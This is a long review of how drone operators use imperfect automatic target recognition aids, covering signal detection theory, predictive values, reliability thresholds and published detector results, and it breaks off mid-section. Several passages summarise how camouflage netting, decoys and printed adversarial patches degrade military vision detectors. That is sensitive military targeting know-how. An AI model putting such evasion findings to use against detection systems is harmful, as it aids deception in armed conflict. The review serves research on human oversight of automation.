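# Operator use of imperfect target recognition aids when supervising several drones

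## The operator, the recognition aid and the experiments

A drone, or uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft without a pilot on board. People on the ground fly it or supervise the software that does. Since the early 2000s, military laboratories have studied whether one person could run several drones at once. Each drone sends back images of the ground, and nobody can study several streams of images closely while doing the rest of the job. A recognition aid, also called automatic target recognition (ATR), is software that marks likely targets in those images so that the operator only has to accept or reject the marks. Operators catch some of the aid's mistakes and miss others, and researchers have run a fair number of experiments, nearly all in simulators, to find out why.

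### What the operator does

*Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) describes how the US Army staffed its Hunter and Shadow reconnaissance drones at the time. A team of four ran them: a mission commander, a pilot for take-off and landing, an operator who flew the aircraft and watched its systems, and a payload operator who worked the camera, found targets and described them to mission command. The Army intended to merge the flying and camera jobs, then give the one remaining operator several vehicles. *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (Wickens and Dixon, 2002) describes the aim as going from two pilots for one vehicle to one pilot for two or more vehicles.

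One operator can supervise several drones only if software does most of the flying. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, use a scheme of three nested control loops from earlier work by Cummings and colleagues. The inner loop keeps the aircraft stable, the middle loop guides it along its route and around threats, and the outer loop covers decisions about the mission and the camera. An operator with several drones has to work mostly in the outer loop. Monitoring the vehicles' health (engine, communications and so on) spans all three loops.

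Monitoring the health of several drones can take a surprising amount of time. Porat and colleagues had five experienced military operators watch five simulated drones each, comparing 13 displayed values per vehicle with a paper checklist. One pass over one vehicle took five minutes, and tracing a fault to its source took 13 minutes on average. A display that flagged abnormal values and showed all the vehicles together cut the pass to two minutes. Across their studies, they concluded that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones but could manage the missions and cameras of only three. This difference is a reason to be wary of any claim that one person can "handle" some number of drones.

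The operator also reads and answers messages and examines images. In *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles*, Carretta, Patzek and colleagues (2009) include detecting and identifying objects on the ground among the operator's key responsibilities. In one of their experiments, participants searched one, two or four live-motion videos at a time without any aid. Other simulations deliver still images in a queue. The operator opens them one by one, and an image that waits too long disappears.

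### What the aid gets right and wrong

A recognition aid usually draws a box around an object or highlights it. Each of its judgements falls into one of four classes when compared with what is actually on the ground.

| | Target present | No target present |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid marks it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Aid stays silent** | Miss | Correct rejection |

The *threshold* is the strength of evidence at which the aid raises an alert. With a lower threshold, the aid misses fewer targets but raises more false alarms. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) note in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* that designers of alerting systems have generally preferred low thresholds, accepting many more false alarms than misses.

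*Sensitivity* is how well the aid separates targets from everything else, wherever the threshold sits. The usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory. In its simplest form the theory treats the evidence for targets and for non-targets as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their peaks:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

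The measure d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) describes how well an aid tells targets from non-targets. The hit rate is the share of targets that the aid marks, the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it marks, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. An aid that marks 84% of targets and 16% of non-targets has a d′ of about 2. If the designer lowers the threshold, the same aid might mark 93% of targets and 31% of non-targets, and d′ is still about 2. The aid now marks objects on less evidence, but it is no better at telling targets from non-targets. The same formula applies to a person who judges the images unaided.

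*Reliability*, the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, changes with the threshold. If 10 of every 100 objects are targets, the aid judges about 84 of the 100 correctly at the stricter setting and about 72 at the looser one. A reliability figure alone is therefore weak evidence of how good the software is or which kind of error the operator will face.

### What the operator does with it

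Wickens and colleagues use the psychologist Joachim Meyer's distinction between two ways of depending on an alerting aid. *Compliance* is acting on the aid when it raises an alert. A highly compliant operator drops other work at once and turns to whatever the aid has marked. *Reliance* is attending to other work instead of the raw images while the aid is silent. An operator can show one without the other. Someone who has seen the aid miss several targets may respond immediately to every alert and still search the unmarked images.

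*Dependence* is the general word for following the aid, in either way, but usage varies. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), for instance, uses "reliance" for dependence in general. It also gives the standard terms *misuse*, for accepting incorrect advice, and *disuse*, for rejecting correct advice. *Verification* is looking at the raw image, or at other evidence, before deciding.

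Under *management by consent* the system acts only after the operator approves, while under *management by exception* it acts unless the operator objects. If a busy operator never opens an image, the system takes no action under consent and may lose a target, but under exception it goes ahead even when it is wrong. In a simulated target-acquisition task summarised by Porat and colleagues, Ruff and colleagues (2002) found better performance under consent than under exception or manual control.

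### The University of Illinois simulation

Wickens and Dixon based their simulation on an analysis of what Hunter and Shadow pilots do. A single 19-inch screen shows four windows: a camera view of the terrain, a map, a message box and a set of four health gauges. The coordinates of the next destination appear in the message box for 15 seconds, and the pilot reads them and flies there. A conspicuous building stands at the destination. The pilot puts the drone into a circling pattern, zooms in and answers a question about what is there, such as how many tanks are next to the building and on which side.

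On the way, the pilot also looks for "targets of opportunity", camouflaged bunkers so small and faint that people rarely see them without looking straight at them. Meanwhile, the bars on the health gauges drift up and down. When a bar enters its red zone, a system has failed, and the pilot has about 30 seconds to report it. Eighteen pilots flew this first version in 2002, with one drone and no recognition aid. A version with two drones followed in 2003, with 24 pilots.

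The 2005 experiment used an imperfect auditory alarm for the health gauges. Thirty-nine student pilots each flew one drone, in four groups: one with no alarm, one with a perfect alarm, and two with alarms that the experimenters called 60% reliable. Each pilot met ten system failures. One imperfect alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure; the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The 60% figure evidently comes from counting the four errors against the ten failures. It leaves out the long periods when nothing was wrong and the alarm correctly stayed silent, so it cannot be compared with the share of images that a recognition aid classifies correctly.

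Nothing marked the bunkers for the pilots. Nor were targets marked in Dixon and Wickens's *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, the best-known article from this line of work, where participants searched for targets and monitored system parameters while steering one simulated drone. The Illinois group's findings about false alarms and misses come from a system health alarm that competes with the target search for the pilot's visual attention. They may well apply to recognition aids too, since the logic of alerts and silence is the same, but that is an inference by analogy.

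### ALOA and one weapon-release trial

The Air Force's Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) simulation comes closer to the recognition problem. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) sets out several levels of automation for each of four jobs: allocating tasks to vehicles, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. Experimenters can change the level for one job and observe the effect on the others. Ruff and Calhoun (2013) report a series of such experiments at the Air Force Research Laboratory in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*. In the earliest, on routing, participants took longer when automation was high because they spent the time checking an aid they could not fully trust.

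In one later configuration, the participant supervises four drones on two monitors for two hours. The software assigns the routes without error. The participant counts green diamonds among other symbols in 60 images, approves or refuses a weapon strike for another 60, clicks on 48 unidentified aircraft, and handles 16 health warnings and 16 radio prompts. There are also some chat questions and small arithmetic problems. The load is light by design, at about two events a minute.

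A weapon-release trial begins when a drone passes a target location and a new row appears in the queue. The participant clicks on the row to open a photograph of terrain with two to seven tanks laid over it. Some are hostile and some friendly, and the two types differ only slightly in their dimensions and gun barrel length. The aid has already put red boxes on one to five of the tanks to mark them as ones that should be struck. It also recommends an answer, either "Authorize" or "Do Not Authorize", and the participant must confirm that answer or click on the other one. The participant has 20 seconds to do all of this, including opening the image.

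In one sample image, the aid has boxed four tanks. The two on the left are hostile (hits) and the two on the right are friendly (false alarms). The aid has missed a fifth tank, in the centre, which is also hostile. A participant who compares the barrels carefully should presumably refuse the strike. If the aid recommends "Authorize", refusing means overriding it, and a participant who is behind on the queue has a strong incentive to click "confirm" and move on.

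The trial is a case of management by consent, since nothing happens until the participant clicks. The experimenters record whether the decision was correct, whether it agreed with the aid (their measure of dependence) and whether the participant opened the image at all. These measures are sensible but coarse. They do not distinguish a participant who studied every barrel and decided wrongly from one who never looked at them. And because one answer covers the whole photograph, the experimenters cannot tell whether a wrong decision came from a false box or a missing one. The aid's recommendation was right 86.7% of the time for one group and 60% for the other, and the participants with the better aid decided more accurately.

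### Advice on which vehicle to send

Some of the most careful work on accepting and rejecting advice involves no images. In the task that Gegoff and colleagues used, an adviser called the Recommender proposes which of two uncrewed vehicles (aircraft, ground vehicles or boats) to send on a mission. Each vehicle has a travel time, a fuel consumption and a score for how easily others could discover it, and each mission weights these three qualities differently. Hazards on the map, such as thunderstorms, change a vehicle's values if they lie on its path. The Recommender labels its choice Plan A and the other vehicle Plan B, and the participant has 60 seconds to choose. Each of the 193 participants had 120 missions.

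The Recommender errs either by leaving a relevant hazard out of its calculation or by getting the size of the effect wrong, such as adding 10 minutes to a journey when the map shows 14. Sometimes it still recommends the better vehicle despite such an error, but Gegoff and colleagues count those missions as unreliable. Their reliability levels of 65% and 90% therefore cover the accuracy of the information as well as the plan. Participants had to judge both, and a "hit" means that the participant rightly chose Plan A and correctly judged whether the information was accurate.

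The screen shows all the evidence needed to check the Recommender as numbers, so a participant with enough time and patience can work out whether its recommendation is right. In an image, a few blurred pixels under a tree can't be identified however long someone looks at them. This setting is therefore better evidence of whether people bother to verify than of how well verification works on images.

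### Planted errors

In all these experiments, the aid's error rate was set in advance. Experimenters usually plant the errors so that they know the truth about every image or mission and can score every decision. They can also change one property of the aid while holding the others constant. The two imperfect alarms at Illinois, for example, made the same number of errors and differed only in the mix of false alarms and misses, a difference that would be hard to isolate with real detectors. Planting errors also means that an error that would occur once a month in service can occur several times in an hour.

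The experimenter knows the alarm's reliability exactly, but a pilot who has heard only three false alarms has little evidence for judging it, whatever its nominal reliability.

A more serious gap concerns which images the aid gets wrong. Real recognition software has trouble with particular conditions, such as a vehicle half under a tree, an odd viewing angle, poor light or a type of target that the designers never tested. Many of these are hard for people too. Suppose that the aid and an operator working alone each misjudge 10 images in 100. If their errors are unrelated, they coincide on about one image, and an operator who checks everything can catch nine of the aid's ten errors. If both fail on the same ten images, checking catches none. Experiments that plant errors without regard to the difficulty of the scene resemble the first case, and will tend to overstate how well human oversight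 works.

However, an operator can take a murky image as a sign that the aid may be less reliable, and planting errors without regard to the scene removes that sign. An operator who had learned when the aid fails might check murky images more carefully and accept its answers on clear ones. It is unclear which effect would be larger in service. None of the experiments described above varied the link between difficult scenes and the aid's errors, so this argument is based on how cameras, detectors and eyes work, not on measured behaviour.

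## How often an alert is right

Most current recognition aids are neural networks trained on images in which people drew boxes around the objects of interest. For each new image, the network produces candidate boxes, each with a score, usually between 0 and 1. The score is high when the pixels in the box resemble the targets in the training images. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the operator is alerted only to boxes that score above it.

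*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) simulated a search by up to five drones for fires, road collisions and oil spills. Each drone took a photograph every 16 metres. A small vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question, then scored the photograph by estimating the probability that the answer was "yes" to a question such as whether flames or smoke were visible. The threshold lay between 0.55 and 0.74 depending on the type of incident, so a photograph that scored 0.6 could reach the operator on one type of mission but not on another. A score of 0.6 can be read as a 60% chance only if someone has checked the scores against photographs like the ones the drone is taking.

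*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) gives counts for one aid at two thresholds. The aid warned student pilots about aircraft that would pass too close. It was not a recognition aid, but the same arithmetic applies to one. Of 80 aircraft, 46 were real conflicts. At the neutral threshold, the aid warned of 36 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms. At a lower threshold, it warned of 42 and raised 16 false alarms. The lower threshold therefore prevented six misses but added six false alarms, and the aid judged 60 of the 80 aircraft correctly at both settings. A designer who thinks a missed conflict is worse than a needless warning would accept that exchange. The lower threshold added so few false alarms per extra conflict detected only because more than half of the aircraft were conflicts.

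### Twenty targets in a thousand objects

The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of the aid's alerts that are correct. The *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of its silences that are correct. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, define them as:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}} \qquad \text{NPV} = \frac{\text{correct rejections}}{\text{correct rejections} + \text{misses}}$$

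Manzey and colleagues assume that people who work with an alarm form a more or less accurate picture of these two values from experience, but not of its hit rate and false-alarm rate. The two pairs of numbers can be very far apart. If *b* is the base rate (the share of objects that really are targets), *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{bH}{bH + (1-b)F}$$

Suppose drones photograph 1,000 objects, and 20 of them are targets. The aid marks 90% of the targets and wrongly marks 5% of the other objects. It therefore raises 18 true alerts (90% of 20) and 49 false ones (5% of 980), so about 27% of its 67 alerts are right. Of the 933 objects it doesn't mark, 931 (99.8%) are not targets.

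Now give the same aid 1,000 objects of which 500 are targets.

| | 20 targets in 1,000 | 500 targets in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 18 | 450 |
| False alerts | 49 | 25 |
| Missed targets | 2 | 50 |
| Correct silences | 931 | 475 |
| Alerts that are right (PPV) | 27% | 95% |
| Silences that are right (NPV) | 99.8% | 90% |
| Reliability | 94.9% | 92.5% |

The software is identical in both columns. An operator viewing the first set of images would find that nearly three in four alerts were wrong, while an operator viewing the second would rarely see a false alarm. Reliability does not reflect this difference and is slightly higher in the first column. Software that never raised an alert would correctly classify 98% of the objects in that column.

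Odds make the effect easier to see. The first set has 20 targets and 980 non-targets, so the odds of a target are 1 to 49. The aid marks 90% of targets and 5% of non-targets, so an alert multiplies the odds by 18, giving 18 to 49. In the second set the odds start at 1 to 1, and an alert raises them to 18 to 1. An alert is equally strong evidence in both sets, but it is less likely to be right in the first because targets are rarer there.

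In the first set, a higher hit rate would barely increase the share of alerts that are right. If the aid found all 20 targets and still marked 5% of the rest, 29% of its alerts would be right. Reducing false alarms would help far more, and the easiest way to do that is to set a stricter threshold. The table below assumes that the scores follow the two equal bell curves of signal detection theory, with a d′ of about 2.9, the value implied by a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate.

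| Non-targets marked | Targets found, of 20 | False alerts, of 980 | PPV, 2% targets | PPV, 50% targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 10 | 60% | 99% |
| 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 95% |
| 10% | 19 | 98 | 16% | 90% |

When targets are rare, going from the middle row to the bottom one finds one more target but adds 49 false alerts. Whether that is worth it depends on how serious a missed target is and how long the operator needs to dismiss a false alert. A designer who tunes the threshold on a set of images in which half contain targets will see nothing alarming in any of the three rows.

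This problem has long been known in other fields. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997), Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba showed that even a collision alarm with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming, because collisions are rare. Wickens and Colcombe note that well over half of the conflict alerts in some air traffic control systems may be false.

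Manzey and colleagues gave participants a simulated quality-control job with an alarm and varied only the base rate, or how often critical events occurred. This produced PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, while the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41. People respond to such differences, for instance by ignoring alarms that are usually wrong, so a finding from an experiment with plentiful targets may not hold where targets are scarce.

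Including many targets saves experimenters time, as planting errors does. To observe 50 misses by an aid that misses 10% of targets, they need 500 targets. If only 2% of objects are targets, they need 25,000 objects.

Reconnaissance has no single base rate either. A drone that flies over empty hills and then a vehicle park moves from one column of the first table towards the other within minutes. The operator sees the same box on the screen in both places, but it is far less likely to be right over the hills.

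### What current recognisers achieve

Computer-vision researchers seldom report a false-alarm rate, because nobody can count the non-targets in a photograph, which include every bush and patch of grass. They report *recall*, which is the hit rate, and *precision*, which is another name for positive predictive value. Precision therefore depends on how many targets the test images contain, which is usually many.

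Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained a small, fast detector on 1,700 drone images with over 4,100 labelled objects in seven classes, including tanks, soldiers, radars and artillery. On greyscale images it reached a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.67, so about one mark in four was wrong and the detector missed a third of the objects. Light artificial fog and blur lowered precision to 0.62 and recall to 0.56. The images contain more than two labelled objects each on average. Over mostly empty ground, the same detector would have many more chances to raise a false alarm for each real object.

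The comparison between conditions is less reliable than it looks. Shuvo and colleagues made their "thermal" images by recolouring greyscale ones and their "night vision" images by brightening greyscale ones and adding a green tint. Neither process adds information, yet the detector scored clearly better on both sets than on the greyscale images by the paper's main measure. This suggests that all the figures are uncertain by several points. They also trained the detector afresh for each condition, so it was never tested on fog without having been trained on it.

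A common summary measure is *mean average precision* (mAP). Researchers lower the threshold, record the precision at each level of recall, average the results, and then average again over the object classes. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box closely enough. mAP is mainly useful for comparing the same detector across conditions, or several detectors on the same images. Because it combines results from many thresholds, an mAP of 27 out of 100 doesn't mean that 27% of alerts are right at the threshold an operator uses.

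*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors for a European defence consortium. The test used military footage that only the consortium holds, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles. On aerial images, the best detector scored 19 out of 100 as supplied, on a measure that counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of their combined area. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised the best score to 27. For small objects in aerial images (under 32 by 32 pixels), no detector scored above 10 on a stricter version of the measure.

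Those scores understate what an operator would get from a purpose-built aid. Liezenga and colleagues gave the detectors no military training images, and they point out that some boxes counted as errors enclosed a tank but left out its gun barrel. That omission wouldn't matter to an operator. But the detectors' task was easier than the operator's, because they only had to identify vehicles. If most vehicles in an area are civilian, nearly every alert can correctly mark a vehicle even though most alerts don't mark an enemy tank.

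### Unfamiliar ground, weather, camouflage and decoys

Detectors do worse on images unlike those they were trained on. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) measured this drop in performance for vehicles in real infrared drone images. They trained a detector on three image collections and tested it on five.

| Test images | mAP | mAP after training on real images from that collection |
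|---|---|---|
| The three training collections | 63.3 | |
| New collection, similar height and viewpoint | 50.8 | 67.5 |
| New collection, flown much lower | 25.6 | 52.3 |

The last column helps show whether the score dropped because the new scenes were harder or because they were unfamiliar. With suitable training images, the detector did better on the first new collection than on its original one, so those scenes were unfamiliar rather than especially hard. The low-altitude collection remained more difficult even after training, but unfamiliarity still accounted for more than half of the lost score.

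A force that expects to operate somewhere new may have no infrared images from there. Eker and colleagues used generative models to turn colour photographs of the new scenes into artificial infrared images, which raised the low-altitude score from 25.6 to as much as 40.6. Converting the photographs to greyscale instead raised it to 33.7, so much of the benefit came from exposure to the layout of the scenes.

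Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for recognising objects in drone video, had the same trouble on its first deployment. In Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan described terrain with more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals, and said the team needed the first five days in a new place to refine the software. The news site Nordot, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow, compared with 84% for soldiers. These figures are older and second-hand, and they don't include false alarms, so they can't show how often an alert was right.

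Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles and tested it on photographs from the web. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage and netting, which break up a vehicle's outline, lowered the score most, while camouflage that changes only the surface pattern lowered it much less. Adding artificial foliage and netting to some of the training photographs raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9.

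The photographs in that test were close-ups taken from the ground, and a person could usually see the vehicle clearly. The detector mainly had difficulty telling one type of vehicle from another. Camouflage may completely hide a vehicle from a drone at altitude, so the loss could be larger there.

Decoys add false alarms. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) mentions dummy tanks and mock airbases as long-established ways of misleading aerial reconnaissance, but gives no figures for how detectors respond to them. Suppose that an enemy sets out one dummy for every real tank, and that the dummies score as high as the tanks. Raising the threshold then removes tanks and dummies at the same rate, so at most half of the alerts can be right at any setting. A stricter threshold can reduce ordinary false alarms from rocks and sheds, but it doesn't filter out good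 decoys, which may well deceive the operator who opens the image too.

### One model on every drone

In the October 2026 simulation by Sautenkov and colleagues, every drone carried a copy of the same small model. The drones located the incident in 244 of 255 missions. The operator would have received a median of 37 photographs per mission, not all of which showed the incident. The median precision was 0.57 for wildfires, 0.68 for burning buildings, 0.74 for collisions and 0.95 for oil spills. At a precision of 0.57, an operator would have to dismiss about 16 of 37 photographs.

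The incidents were artificial images pasted into satellite maps, and the researchers chose the questions and thresholds on the same maps they used for the test, so precision on new maps would probably be lower. Precision also depends on how often incidents occur, and all 255 missions contained one. On a flight with no incident, every photograph the aid reports is a false alarm, so precision is zero.

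Many of the false reports may also have been repeated reports of the same objects. Each photograph covers about 170 metres of ground and the next is taken 16 metres further on, so the same roof can appear in about ten photographs in a row. If the model mistakes the roof for a fire in one, it will probably do so in several.

Drones that run copies of one model can also make the same mistakes, because the copies have the same gaps in their training. The copies give identical scores for identical images. Two drones never take quite identical images, because height, angle and light differ, so the copies do not make every mistake together. Stein and colleagues attribute failures on unfamiliar images partly to *shortcuts*, visual cues that separate the classes well in the training images but not elsewhere. If a detector depends on a clean outline to recognise a tank, it will fail on a tank covered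 in netting, whichever drone it runs on.

A second drone helps much less than it seems to when both drones make the same errors. If five drones fly over the same target with an aid that misses 10% of targets, and their errors are unrelated, all five will miss it about once in 100,000 times. But if the aid misses that 10% because of a kind of netting that was absent from its training, all five will miss the target 10% of the time, just as one drone would.

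The same is true of false alarms. In the example with 20 targets in 1,000 objects, one alert brought the odds to 18 to 49. A second, unrelated alert on the same object would multiply the odds by 18 again, raising the chance of a real target from 27% to about 87%. If the second drone carries the same model and would mistake the same water tank for a target, the chance stays at 27%. In both cases, the operator's screen shows two drones agreeing. Real fleets presumably fall between these extremes, but none of the 2026 tests measured where.

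Running a different detection model on some of the drones would help against certain failures. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested printed patches on the hulls of uncrewed boats, designed to suppress detection by a camera. When the attacker had full or partial knowledge of the detector, the patches made detectors from one widely used family miss 18% to 29% of the boats they had found without the patch. A detector with a different architecture missed 5% to 8%. Each rate comes from 33 to 37 images, so 5% to 8% means two or three boats, but the gap between the two kinds of detector is fairly wide.

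Using a variety of models helps less when the image is poor. All eight model families that Liezenga and colleagues tested did badly on small objects seen from the air, even though some had quite different designs. Nearly all of them were trained on the same public collection of everyday photographs, and a distant truck covers the same few pixels whatever the model's architecture.

*Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) notes that designers make camouflage to defeat individual sensors, such as visible-light or infrared cameras. Its system uses spectral, polarisation and infrared images together and combines the separate decisions. It reached 82.7 mAP on the researchers' own collection of camouflaged vehicles, ahead of methods that merge the image features first. This score isn't comparable with those above because it comes from a different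 set of images. Netting that matches the colour of the surrounding leaves may not match their temperature or the way they polarise light, so agreement between such sensors should give the operator stronger evidence than agreement between two copies of the same camera and model.

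## How reliable an aid must be to help

Current detectors make so many mistakes on unfamiliar ground that an operator might do better without them. Researchers usually cite a threshold of about 70% reliability, below which an aid tends to be worse than none. This threshold comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), in which Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies that compared performance with and without an imperfect aid.

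### The 70% estimate

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how Wickens and Dixon reached this figure. The FAA had to decide whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to put on controllers' main screens. Wickens and Dixon accepted a study only if it had an unaided condition, participants could always see the raw data, the aid's reliability could be calculated, and participants knew the aid might be wrong. Rein and colleagues count 16 such studies, not 20, with 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance.

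Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. In a few studies with several levels of reliability, the scores went up to 2 or down to −2. They then fitted a straight line to the scores. It crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

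That interval is for the point where the line crosses zero, and it assumes that one line fits all the tasks. An aid above 77% may therefore still not help. The scores are also crude, since a large benefit in a small experiment can score 0 while a trivial benefit in a large one scores 1.

Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with effect sizes instead. Their measure was Cohen's *d*, the difference between the aided and unaided averages divided by the standard deviation. They dropped seven of the studies, mostly because these had no direct comparison with an unaided condition, and added three others, which left 12 studies and 34 comparisons. The new line was

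$$d = 7.11 \times \text{reliability} - 4.64$$

and it crossed zero at 65%. That looks like a confirmation, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Even this is probably too narrow, because Rein and colleagues treated several comparisons from the same study as if they were independent. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in effect size. A selection of their comparisons gives an idea of the scatter:

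| Task | Aid's reliability | Effect of the aid (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated aircraft flight | 60% | −2.37 to 0.37 |
| Simulated drone, system health alarm | 64% | −0.78 to −0.42 |
| Artificial visual search | 67% | 2.89 and 3.23 |
| Combat identification | 75% | 0.75 |
| Baggage screening | 78% | 0.61 to 2.46 |
| Simulated drone, system health alarm | 80% | −0.33 and −0.02 |
| Combat identification | 88% | 1.59 |

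The aids at 64% and 67% are almost equally reliable, yet one made people somewhat worse and the other made them far better.

All nine negative effects come from two studies of similar tasks by the same research group. One is the Illinois drone simulation with the alarm for system failures. Rein and colleagues point out that the other ten studies alone would give no crossover, because none of them found any harm. Wickens and Dixon had slightly more evidence of harm, since five of their studies found a significant effect, but Rein and colleagues had to drop three of those because they lacked a direct comparison.

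In both studies that found harm, participants used the aid for a secondary task while flying. When the aided task was their only task, the aid never made them worse, but all of those aids were at least 67% reliable, so it is hard to say whether the harm came from low reliability or from having too much else to do. Drone operators always have other work, which is a reason to take those two studies seriously. But combat identification and baggage screening are much closer to recognising targets, and aids helped with both.

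### Why one number can't suit every aid

Reliability figures also depend on whether they count the times an aid correctly stayed silent. The 64% figure for the alarms in the drone simulation, like the 60% figure for the alarms described earlier, evidently excludes them. The recognition aid in the earlier example, which searched 1,000 objects for 20 targets, was 94.9% reliable with correct silences included, far above the 70% line. Without them, its score is 18 hits out of 69 hits, misses and false alarms, or 26%, which is far below the line.

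The FAA had this difficulty. Its engineers had tested the conflict software on about 17,000 pairs of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically. The software's reliability was above the whole confidence interval for the crossover when Rein and colleagues gave it credit for every pair it rightly ignored, but below the whole interval when they gave it no credit for these pairs. They concluded that controllers would have to say which pairs were close enough to count.

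When targets are rare, an aid can miss most of them and still have a high reliability figure. Two of the aids in the meta-analysis were 95% reliable. One, used in an artificial detection task, found only 40% of the signals and had effects of about 0.4 and 0.5. The other, used in a visual search task, found 95% of the signals and had effects of 5.8 and 6.5.

The type of error also matters. In the flight simulation, one of the two 60% reliable aids caught every event but raised a false alarm on 80% of the non-events, while the other raised no false alarms but missed 80% of the events. The aid that raised false alarms had effects of −2.23 and −2.37, and the aid that missed events had effects of −1.01 and 0.37.

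The crossover should also depend on how well the person does alone. An aid that is right 75% of the time can help someone who is right 60% of the time a lot, but it can do very little for someone who is right 95% of the time. Wickens and Colcombe summarise the evidence as showing that people with an aid more reliable than themselves do better than they would alone, but not as well as if they accepted everything it proposed. They add that people depend on an aid less as it gets worse, but may continue to depend on it when its reliability is below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

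### What a person and an aid could achieve together

In theory, an aid never has to make an operator's decisions less accurate, because the operator can ignore it. If people do worse with an aid that is 60% reliable than with none, they must be giving its advice too much weight or spending time on it that they need for something else. The reliability above which an aid helps therefore depends mainly on how people use it.

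Signal detection theory gives the best result that a person and an aid could achieve. Suppose that each forms an impression of how strong the evidence for a target is, that their errors are unrelated, and that the operator adds the two impressions together with weights *a*₁ and *a*₂. The joint sensitivity is then

$$d'_{\text{joint}} = \frac{a_1 d'_1 + a_2 d'_2}{\sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2}}$$

The top of the fraction is the distance between the peaks of the two combined bell curves, and the bottom is their spread. The fraction is largest when each judge's weight is proportional to that judge's own d′, and it then becomes

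$$d'_{\text{joint}} = \sqrt{d'^2_1 + d'^2_2}$$

A person with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2.0 could together reach 2.5. If half of the objects are targets and both thresholds are neutral, the person alone is right 77% of the time, the aid alone 84%, and the two together 89%.

To reach a joint d′ of 2.5, the operator has to know how strong the aid's evidence was each time. Most recognition aids lose some of that information because they only draw a box or leave it out. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), works out the best strategy for this case. The operator should accept weaker evidence when there is a box and require stronger evidence when there isn't. The size of the adjustment depends on how likely a target is, given whether the aid drew a box. For the same person and aid, this strategy gives a joint d′ of about 2.3.

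When targets are rare, the adjustment has to be very large. In the example with 20 targets in 1,000 objects, an operator who weighs both kinds of mistake equally and has no aid should report a target only if the evidence in the image favours one by more than 49 to 1. With an aid, that threshold falls to 2.7 to 1 after an alert and rises to about 465 to 1 when the aid gives no alert. Operators are unlikely to make adjustments that large by feel.

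These calculations assume that the person and the aid make unrelated errors. If their evidence has a correlation of ρ, the best possible result is

$$d'_{\text{joint}} = \sqrt{\frac{d'^2_1 + d'^2_2 - 2\rho\, d'_1 d'_2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

With the person at 1.5 and the aid at 2.0, the joint d′ falls from 2.5 with no correlation to 2.25 at a correlation of 0.25 and 2.08 at 0.5. At 0.75 it is 2.0, so the person adds nothing, because their impression is just a noisier version of the aid's. Drone images that are hard for the aid are often hard for people too. If the correlation were 0.5, an operator who scored 2.08 would seem to be wasting information compared with 2.5, but might be doing as well as anyone could.

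### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people's performance with the predictions of seven strategies. Participants judged whether blue or orange was more common in squares of random blue and orange dots. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour, so the task was hard. Participants worked alone on some trials and had a 93% reliable aid on others. In two of the three experiments, the aid also indicated how strong its evidence was.

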